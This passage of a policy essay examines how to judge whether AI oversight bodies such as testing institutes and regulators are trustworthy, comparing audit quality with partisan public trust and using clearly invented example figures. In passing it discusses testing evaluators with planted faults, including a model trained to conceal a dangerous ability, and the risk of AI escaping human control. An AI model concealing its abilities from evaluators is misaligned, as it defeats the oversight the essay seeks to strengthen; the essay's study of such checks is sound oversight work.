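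On the scale used for the evaluators, the reporting duties deserve a 2 for creating a record that the developer can't lawfully withhold. The public will see much less of it, because California's office publishes only anonymised summaries. The Illinois audits may do more for independence than any voluntary pilot, since a developer can't cancel a legal duty. Only experience will show whether the auditors are competent and whether officials act on what they read. Testing the auditors with planted faults would be worthwhile from the first year.

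### Nuclear regulators, audit offices and the OECD

People in older fields have measured their inspectors for some time, with mixed success. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs peer reviews of nuclear regulators. A country invites senior regulators from other countries, who compare its arrangements with IAEA safety standards, interview staff, watch inspections and make recommendations. The feature most worth copying for AI is the follow-up mission, which usually comes a few years later to see what has changed.

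A peer review can miss a lot because reviewers are invited by the body they review and see mostly what it shows them. In 2007, an IAEA team found Japan's nuclear regulator effectively independent of the government's energy agency, although both belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team suggested that the law could make this independence clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator.

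National audit offices use the Supreme Audit Institutions Performance Measurement Framework, which their international association endorsed in 2016. The 2016 version has 25 indicators in six areas, including independence, ethics and audit quality, each scored from 0 to 4 against written criteria. Assessors examine a sample of audit files as well as the office's rules, so the framework is a better model than a checklist of laws. But it is voluntary, and an office can assess itself and keep the results private. A version for AI oversight institutions should at least make publication of the results automatic.

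The OECD's indicators on the governance of sector regulators score regulators in fields such as energy and telecommunications from 0 (best) to 6. The scores come from a questionnaire on matters such as whether ministers can give the regulator instructions, who sets its budget, and whether its head can take a job in the industry immediately after leaving. The same questions would fit an AI regulator with few changes. They mostly concern formal rules, which makes them easy to answer and to compare across countries but is also their main weakness.

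*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the institute AVERI has proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI in January 2026.

### Whether formal independence means much

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and whatever authority it has at Anthropic depends on Anthropic's permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of these staff, since an auditor normally can't have lived with or dated the people under audit.

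In *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, Maggetti (2007) compared Western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

The best way to judge whether an oversight institution deserves trust is to measure its conduct. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) did this for central banks. In developing countries, how often governors lost their jobs was a much better guide to inflation than the banks' legal independence. For AI evaluators, the equivalent is how often they publish findings that harm the company's interests, and what happens to their access afterwards. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence of this kind. It was a mild test, because METR agreed that the risk was low and Anthropic broadly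 accepted its conclusions about research speed. A much better test would be a report that gave the company a reason to delay a profitable model.

Planted faults also help, because an evaluator who is too friendly to look hard will miss them. They don't show whether the evaluator would publish a real fault, so they answer only part of Gyges's objection. Measurement can't resolve his point about revocable access, which needs a law.

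### Whether disasters are too rare to count

People care most about avoiding catastrophe, but the absence of catastrophe is a very poor measure of whether a regulator deserves trust. Suppose a disaster happens on average once in 40 years under a good regulator and once in 20 under a weak one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 78% with the good regulator and 61% with the weak one. After such a decade, someone who initially thought a good regulator and a weak one equally likely should be only 56% confident that the regulator is good.

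Inspectors in other industries count smaller events that could have led to an accident, such as a failed backup system or two aircraft passing too close. AI had many such events in 2026. Near-miss rates, detection times and scores for finding planted faults can change within a year, so a regulator can learn from them before a disaster.

Small failures may have different causes from large ones, so a regulator could become excellent at preventing small failures while missing large ones. Testers can reduce this risk by planting faults that resemble the feared disaster, such as a model that conceals a dangerous ability, but nobody can be sure the resemblance is close enough.

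### Whether experts are too biased to judge

Many of these measures need experts to decide what counts as a serious fault or an adequate response, and AI safety experts tend to know each other and share assumptions. The lack of settled methods makes this worse. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is still no established way to measure whether an advanced system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature when the audit would rest on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. She works at METR, though she writes in a personal capacity, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

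Her remedy is to publish the evidence, so that critics can reach their own conclusions. Publication is the best reply where it is possible, but the redactions at Anthropic show that it often won't be. Other methods reduce bias without publication. Assessors can score files without knowing which company or institute they came from, and a panel can include people who expect AI to be dangerous and people who don't. The panel should publish how its scores split as well as their average. If the two groups agree, bias towards either view is unlikely to explain the result.

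Testing an inspector with planted faults requires the least judgement, because the testers already know what there is to find. An expert still has to choose realistic faults, but scoring the test only requires checking whether the inspector found them.

### Who checks the checkers

Every check in this section requires a checker, who could also be incompetent or captured. If every checker needs another checker, the chain never ends.

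Oversight can be spread across different kinds of institutions rather than arranged in a chain. A national audit office could test the regulator, which could test the private evaluators, while a parliament examines the audit office and journalists watch the parliament. Each has faults, but they have different funders and different reasons to stay quiet, so they are unlikely to hide the same thing. This protection disappears if they all recruit from the same small group or depend on the same companies for access, which is a real danger in AI.

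Checking also gets easier at each step away from the model. Discovering that a model is hiding an ability takes rare skill. It takes less skill to train a model to hide an ability, seal a description of that ability in an envelope, and open the envelope after the inspector reports. Almost anyone can then count how many of the inspector's reports match the descriptions.

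## Reading trust and trustworthiness together

A government with both a trust survey and an audit of an oversight institution would still need to know whether public trust responds to the quality of the institution's work. Researchers who study trust in machines have developed ways to test this, partly because machines are much easier to experiment on than governments.

### Calibrated and warranted trust

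Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short.

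They also define resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Someone who trusts an excellent autopilot only slightly more than a terrible one has poor resolution. Resolution is easier to apply to oversight institutions than calibration, because calibration needs a common scale for trust and quality, and none exists. Nobody can say whether 60% public trust is too high for an institute that finds 60% of planted faults, but researchers can test whether people trust an institute more if it finds 90% of the faults than if it finds 30%.

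Trust can also match quality by accident. Suppose someone trusts a good testing institute only because her party runs it. Her trust is at the right level for now, but it would stay there if the institute got worse. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) excludes such cases by calling trust warranted only if trustworthiness causes it. Its example is a user who trusts an AI model because of its polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to make better models and interfaces, so this user's trust may often go to good models. But the trust is unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if the developer made it worse and left the interface alone.

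This definition suggests a simple test. Researchers measure people's trust in a model, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it is warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues limit their definition to trust in AI systems, excluding trust between people and trust in an AI system's developer. A person can be able and willing to keep a promise and still fail through bad luck, such as catching a cold. In their view, an AI model has no real intentions and its capabilities are well defined, so cause is easier to establish. An institution is more like a person, because its staff have intentions and its record depends partly on luck.

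The idea is still useful for institutions if researchers allow for two limits. They can't sabotage a regulator to see whether trust falls, so they have to describe regulators with different records to people or wait for a real record to change. And because the public sees so little of a regulator's work, trust that doesn't change with the quality of that work may mean either that people don't care about quality or that they never heard about it.

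Party affiliation is also harder to dismiss as a reason for trusting a regulator than for trusting an autopilot, because a new president can change how the regulator works. People's answers usually have several causes, so for a whole population it makes more sense to ask how much trust responds to the institution's quality than whether that trust is warranted.

### An experiment that varies the record and the party

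Existing experiments have varied either the party in charge of a regulator or the regulator's record. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, varied the party. The US Environmental Protection Agency had defended the spraying of citrus crops with antibiotics under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, using the same scientific evidence each time. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some Democrats that Trump's agency had made the case and others that Biden's had. Among those who read about Biden's agency, 28.6% wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% of those who read about Trump's. They also trusted the agency's evaluation more, although everyone had read the same evidence. All 5,566 participants were Democrats, so the study can't show whether Republicans would respond the same way.

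Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues (2024), in *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, asked 752 politicians, officials, company representatives and other insiders in six EU countries about a fictional energy regulator that an independent committee had criticised. Some respondents read that the regulator had improved by the committee's next visit, and others that it had not. Average trust was 6.3 out of 10 for the improved regulator and 5.2 for the one that had not improved. Whether the regulator was national or European made no significant difference. But these respondents work with regulation, and the public may pay less attention to a regulator's record.

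An experiment could vary both an AI testing institute's record and the party of the president who appointed its head. Each respondent would read about a fictional institute that outside auditors had checked by planting 20 faults for it to find. The institute would find 17 of them in one version and 7 in the other. The description would also say whether that president came from the respondent's own party or the other one. Researchers would randomly assign each respondent one of the four versions and ask whether they trust the institute to find dangerous faults in AI models. The table shows invented results.

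| Share who trust the institute | Good record (17 of 20) | Poor record (7 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Own party in charge | 70% | 62% |
| Other party in charge | 45% | 37% |

A good record raises trust in an institute by 8 percentage points whichever party is in charge, while having one's own party in charge raises it by 25. More people trust a poor institute under their own party (62%) than a good one under the other party (45%).

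Psychologists have a standard score for how well people distinguish a real signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from background noise. It is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and here it would be

d′ = z(share who trust the good institute) − z(share who trust the poor one)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The results are

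own party: z(0.70) − z(0.62) = 0.52 − 0.31 ≈ 0.2

other party: z(0.45) − z(0.37) = −0.13 + 0.33 ≈ 0.2

If the record made no difference, the score would be 0, and a random person who read about the good institute would have a more favourable impression than a random person who read about the poor one 50% of the time. A score of 0.2 means this would happen about 56% of the time, and a score of 1 would mean about 76%.

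In the same data, people are equally bad at telling the institutes apart under either party, but they say "trust" more readily when their own side is in charge. This shifts their answers by about 0.64 standard deviations on the bell curve, roughly three times the effect of the record.

The difference Kappler and colleagues found among insiders was 0.6 standard deviations, which is three times the invented score for the public but still far from perfect. The descriptions were different, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what a good result might look like.

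The score depends heavily on which records people read about, so any report of it should include those records. A d′ of 0.2 would be respectable if the institutes had found 17 and 16 faults, but very poor if they had found 17 and 7. The score also describes the public as a whole, since each person reads only one version. Lee and See cite studies of automation in which some people's trust varied a lot with the machine's performance while other people's hardly changed. An 8-point effect could likewise come from a small group who care a lot about the record and a large group who ignore it.

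The experiment would probably overstate how much quality affects trust in real life, because every participant learns about the record. If only one person in ten would normally hear about it, an 8-point effect would shrink to less than 1 point. In the survey equation, the experiment estimates b but not v, how much of the real quality people can see.

Researchers could also test whether the party effect reflects a reasonable worry about interference by telling a random half of the respondents that the institute's head has a fixed term and that the president can't change its budget. If it does, the 25-point effect should shrink in that half. If the effect stays the same, loyalty is the more likely explanation.

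About 1,200 respondents would be enough to detect an 8-point effect reliably. Testing whether the record matters more to one party's supporters than to the other's would take about four times as many for a difference of the same size, because it compares two uncertain estimates.

### Comparing real changes in quality and government

Survey experiments show how people respond to a paragraph they have just read. To find out how trust changes outside a survey, researchers can compare times when an institution's quality changed with times when only the government changed.

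The US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, is an example of the second kind. Binder, Couture and Smit (2024) analysed Gallup polls from 2001 to 2023 in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*. Supporters of the president's party were about 25 points more likely than independents to have confidence in the Federal Reserve's chair, while supporters of the opposition were only about 4 points more likely. In a separate survey, Democrats were the less trusting party in Trump's first term and Republicans were under Biden, even though Jerome Powell was chair under both presidents. But the economy also changed a lot over this period, and the study doesn't measure how well the bank did its job.

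For an AI testing institute, regular planted-fault tests would provide the missing measure. Researchers could then estimate

effect of quality = change in trust in the institute − change in trust in a similar body whose quality stayed the same

effect of party = ½ × (change among the incoming party's supporters − change among the outgoing party's supporters)

The second formula includes a half because a change of government gives one group a president from its own party and takes one away from the other, so the difference between the groups' shifts counts the party effect twice. In Pew's polls on the government's ability to regulate AI, for example, the parties' shifts differ by 29 points, which gives a party effect of 14.5 points.

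Suppose an institute loses its best staff, and the share of planted faults it finds drops from 85% to 50%. The auditors publish this, and trust in the institute falls from 52% to 46%. Over the same period trust in a similar agency falls from 55% to 52%, so the effect of quality is

−6 − (−3) = −3 points

Two years later a new president takes office, and the institute still finds 50% of the faults. Trust rises from 36% to 56% among the new president's supporters and falls from 56% to 38% among the other side's. The effect of party is

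½ × (20 + 18) = 19 points

These invented figures would mean that a serious decline in the institute's work mattered much less to the public than the choice of president.

The comparison with the similar agency assumes that, without the staff losses, trust in the institute would have changed as much as trust in the agency did. It also assumes that the bad news didn't affect trust in the agency, which is doubtful if people don't distinguish one technical body from another. The party estimate assumes that the institute's quality stayed the same through the change of government, so auditors should test the institute shortly before and after the change.

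Trust may also lag behind real improvements, as the OECD (2026) suggests in *Drivers of trust over time*. In Greece, unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025 and the government sped up public services, yet the OECD reports that trust in the national government dropped between 2023 and 2025. Researchers who stopped measuring after a year might conclude that people don't care about quality when they simply haven't noticed the change. But if researchers wait five years, many other things will have changed too, making it harder to tell what affected trust.

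They should therefore record both when quality changed and when the public could have learned about it. If trust falls only after the auditors publish, people are responding to the publication. Politicians may also use a bad audit to attack the government, which would turn news about quality into an elite cue. If trust falls among both parties' supporters, such attacks are less likely to be the main cause.

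A single change of government is too little evidence. Combining data from many institutions and countries would help, as long as the quality measures are comparable. Researchers should include both improvements and declines in quality, because people may respond to them differently.

### Why trust is still worth measuring

Even if trust is a poor measure of how good an institution is, it may affect what the institution can achieve. The best-known version of this argument comes from research on policing. The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that people are more willing to obey the law and help the police when officers follow procedural justice, which means treating people with respect, deciding neutrally and letting them explain themselves. In surveys, people who think the police treat them fairly also say they obey the law more. But Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal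 compliance*, reviewed the newer studies and still found no good evidence that better treatment causes people to comply. The surveys could also be explained by people who already respect the law having a better opinion of the police.

Evidence on trust in government has a similar weakness. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) combined 61 studies and found that trust was weakly to moderately related to compliance, voter turnout and the policies people support. A review of 67 studies, *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found small to moderate correlations between trust and outcomes such as vaccination. These correlations can't show how much behaviour would change if trust rose.

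States United's *When Americans Trust Elections, They Are More Likely To Vote* has the advantage of using official voting records instead of people's own accounts. In October 2024 the organisation asked Americans how confident they were that officials would count their vote as they intended, and later checked whether 1,140 of them had voted. It estimated that turnout would have been 3.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher if everyone had been fully confident. The lower figure adjusts for differences such as age, education and interest in politics.

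This probably overstates the effect of confidence on turnout. Someone who doesn't plan to vote has little reason to say she is confident that officials will count her vote, so the decision not to vote may come before the lack of confidence. States United also campaigns for confidence in elections, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the analysis.

Burnitt and colleagues have some of the best evidence on cause because they randomly assigned people to read about Trump's or Biden's agency, then tracked what they did with money. Democrats who read about Trump's agency gave 39% of a small bonus to a group that opposes the spraying, while those who read about Biden's gave 34%. In a follow-up survey three days later, the two groups were willing to pay about the same for orange juice. Politics changed what people said about the regulator and slightly changed their donations, but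 it had no detectable effect on their shopping overall.

An AI regulator needs compliance mainly from companies, so public trust may matter less to it than to the police. The regulator depends more on people who know about problems, such as engineers at AI companies and hospital staff who use the systems. Kappler and colleagues argue that regulators rely on others to volunteer information, and that people do this largely out of trust. Their argument is plausible, but their experiment measured trust, not whether anyone reported anything. An oversight body should survey these groups separately and ask whether they would report a dangerous fault to it. It could then check the answers against the number of reports it receives.

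Public acceptance also matters in a democracy for its own sake. An AI regulator can keep a product from people who want it, or allow one that other people fear. The people affected are entitled to hear the reasons for its decisions and to have some way of changing who decides, even if every decision is technically excellent. This moral argument doesn't depend on whether trust improves compliance. A survey can only show whether people accept the arrangement.

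This doesn't mean a regulator should change a finding because people dislike it. Widespread rejection is a reason for a parliament to review the regulator's powers, but a dangerous fault in a model is still dangerous whatever people think of the regulator. People can also accept an institution without being enthusiastic about it. The OECD thinks that higher trust in the police and courts than in political institutions can be a sign of "skeptical trust," in which citizens judge critically whether each institution meets their expectations.

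A sudden fall in trust might also warn of trouble that the audits have missed, though the evidence for this is the weakest. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people who used automated systems reacted more strongly when reliability fell than when it rose. This may not apply to a testing institute, which the public doesn't use. In Greece, trust in the government peaked at over 50% in 2004 and was already falling before the depression that began in 2009–10. The fall may have been a warning, or trust may just have been returning to normal after the 2004 Athens Olympics.

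False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose that an institute develops a serious weakness in one year out of 20, and that trust falls sharply in 60% of those years and in 20% of the others, mostly for political reasons. After a sharp fall, the chance of a serious weakness is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19) ≈ 14%

Now suppose the government counts only the years in which trust falls among both parties' supporters. If that happens in 50% of the bad years and 4% of the others, the chance that such a year is a bad one rises to about 40%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the figures for each party are a better warning sign than the total. Even a 40% chance justifies only an extra audit, not the conclusion that the institute has failed.

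### What to do when the measures disagree

When tests show that an institution works well but many people distrust it, making its record easier to check is better than advertising, because a bad institution could run the same advertisements. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) recommends that AI developers use signs of trustworthiness that are difficult to produce, because dishonest developers would find these harder to copy. For example, a testing institute could let its critics choose the faults planted to test it and promise beforehand to publish its score. An institute that expected to do badly would be reluctant to agree to this.

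Who does the checking also matters, as Jaffe and colleagues found with election audits. An institute that one party's supporters distrust should therefore invite observers those supporters respect. This may not win their trust, since most Republicans in Georgia still rejected the 2020 result after a full hand count. But people who want to know whether the institute is any good will be able to find out.

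Before doing any of this, the institution should ask people why they distrust it. Some may object that it has too much power, or that nobody elected the people who run it. Improving its detection rate won't resolve either objection, and only a government or parliament can change the institution's powers.

When an institution is weak but widely trusted, the government should fix it and tell the public. Until it is fixed, other people are relying on its approvals, as foreign regulators relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, and they need to know about the weakness so that they can do their own checks. The government should tell them even though an announcement would lower trust, perhaps just when the institution needs cooperation. If the details would help an attacker, the institution can withhold them until it has fixed the weakness, but it should say at once that there is a problem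 and which approvals it affects.

The announcement should be specific. Jacovi and colleagues argue that warranted distrust is valuable because it lets people use an imperfect system for what it does well. If an institute is good at testing a model's hacking skills but often misses abilities that the model conceals, people should keep trusting it for the first task and stop trusting it for the second, and a general apology would not help them do this.

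Both mistakes can occur at once. In the invented experiment, 62% of people trusted the poor institute when their own party was in charge, while 55% did not trust the good one when the other party was in charge. A government could easily notice only the second mistake, because its opponents are the ones making it. It should give everyone the same evidence rather than aim a campaign only at doubters.

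If an institution scores low on both trust and trustworthiness, publicity should wait until its work has improved, and the government should expect trust to recover slowly. If it scores high on both, the audits should continue anyway, because people who trust an institution have less reason to check whether it is getting worse.

### Reporting the two measures

Governments should publish the quality measures and the trust figures side by side, with trust broken down by political party, and never average the two into one score. Suppose one institute finds 85% of planted faults and 45% of the public trust it, while another finds 35% and 95% trust it. Both would score 65, although the first needs to make its record easier to check and the second is dangerous. A combined score would also let an institution make up for missed faults with better publicity.

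The table shows what a short annual report on an institute might look like for a year when Party A took the presidency from Party B. The figures are invented, and the trust figures cover only people who had heard of the institute.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 96 of 120 (80%) | 54 of 120 (45%) |
| Trust among Party A's supporters | 48% | 66% |
| Trust among Party B's supporters | 58% | 41% |
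| Trust among people with no party | 45% | 44% |
| Share of the public who had heard of the institute | 30% | 31% |

If 45% of these people support each party, total trust goes from 52% to 53%. A minister who saw only the total would think nothing had happened, and one who saw only the figure for Party A's supporters might think the institute had improved. Party B's supporters now trust it less, which is the right direction, but probably because of the new president. The top row shows that the institute now misses more than half of the faults, and the government should find out why before it does anything about trust.
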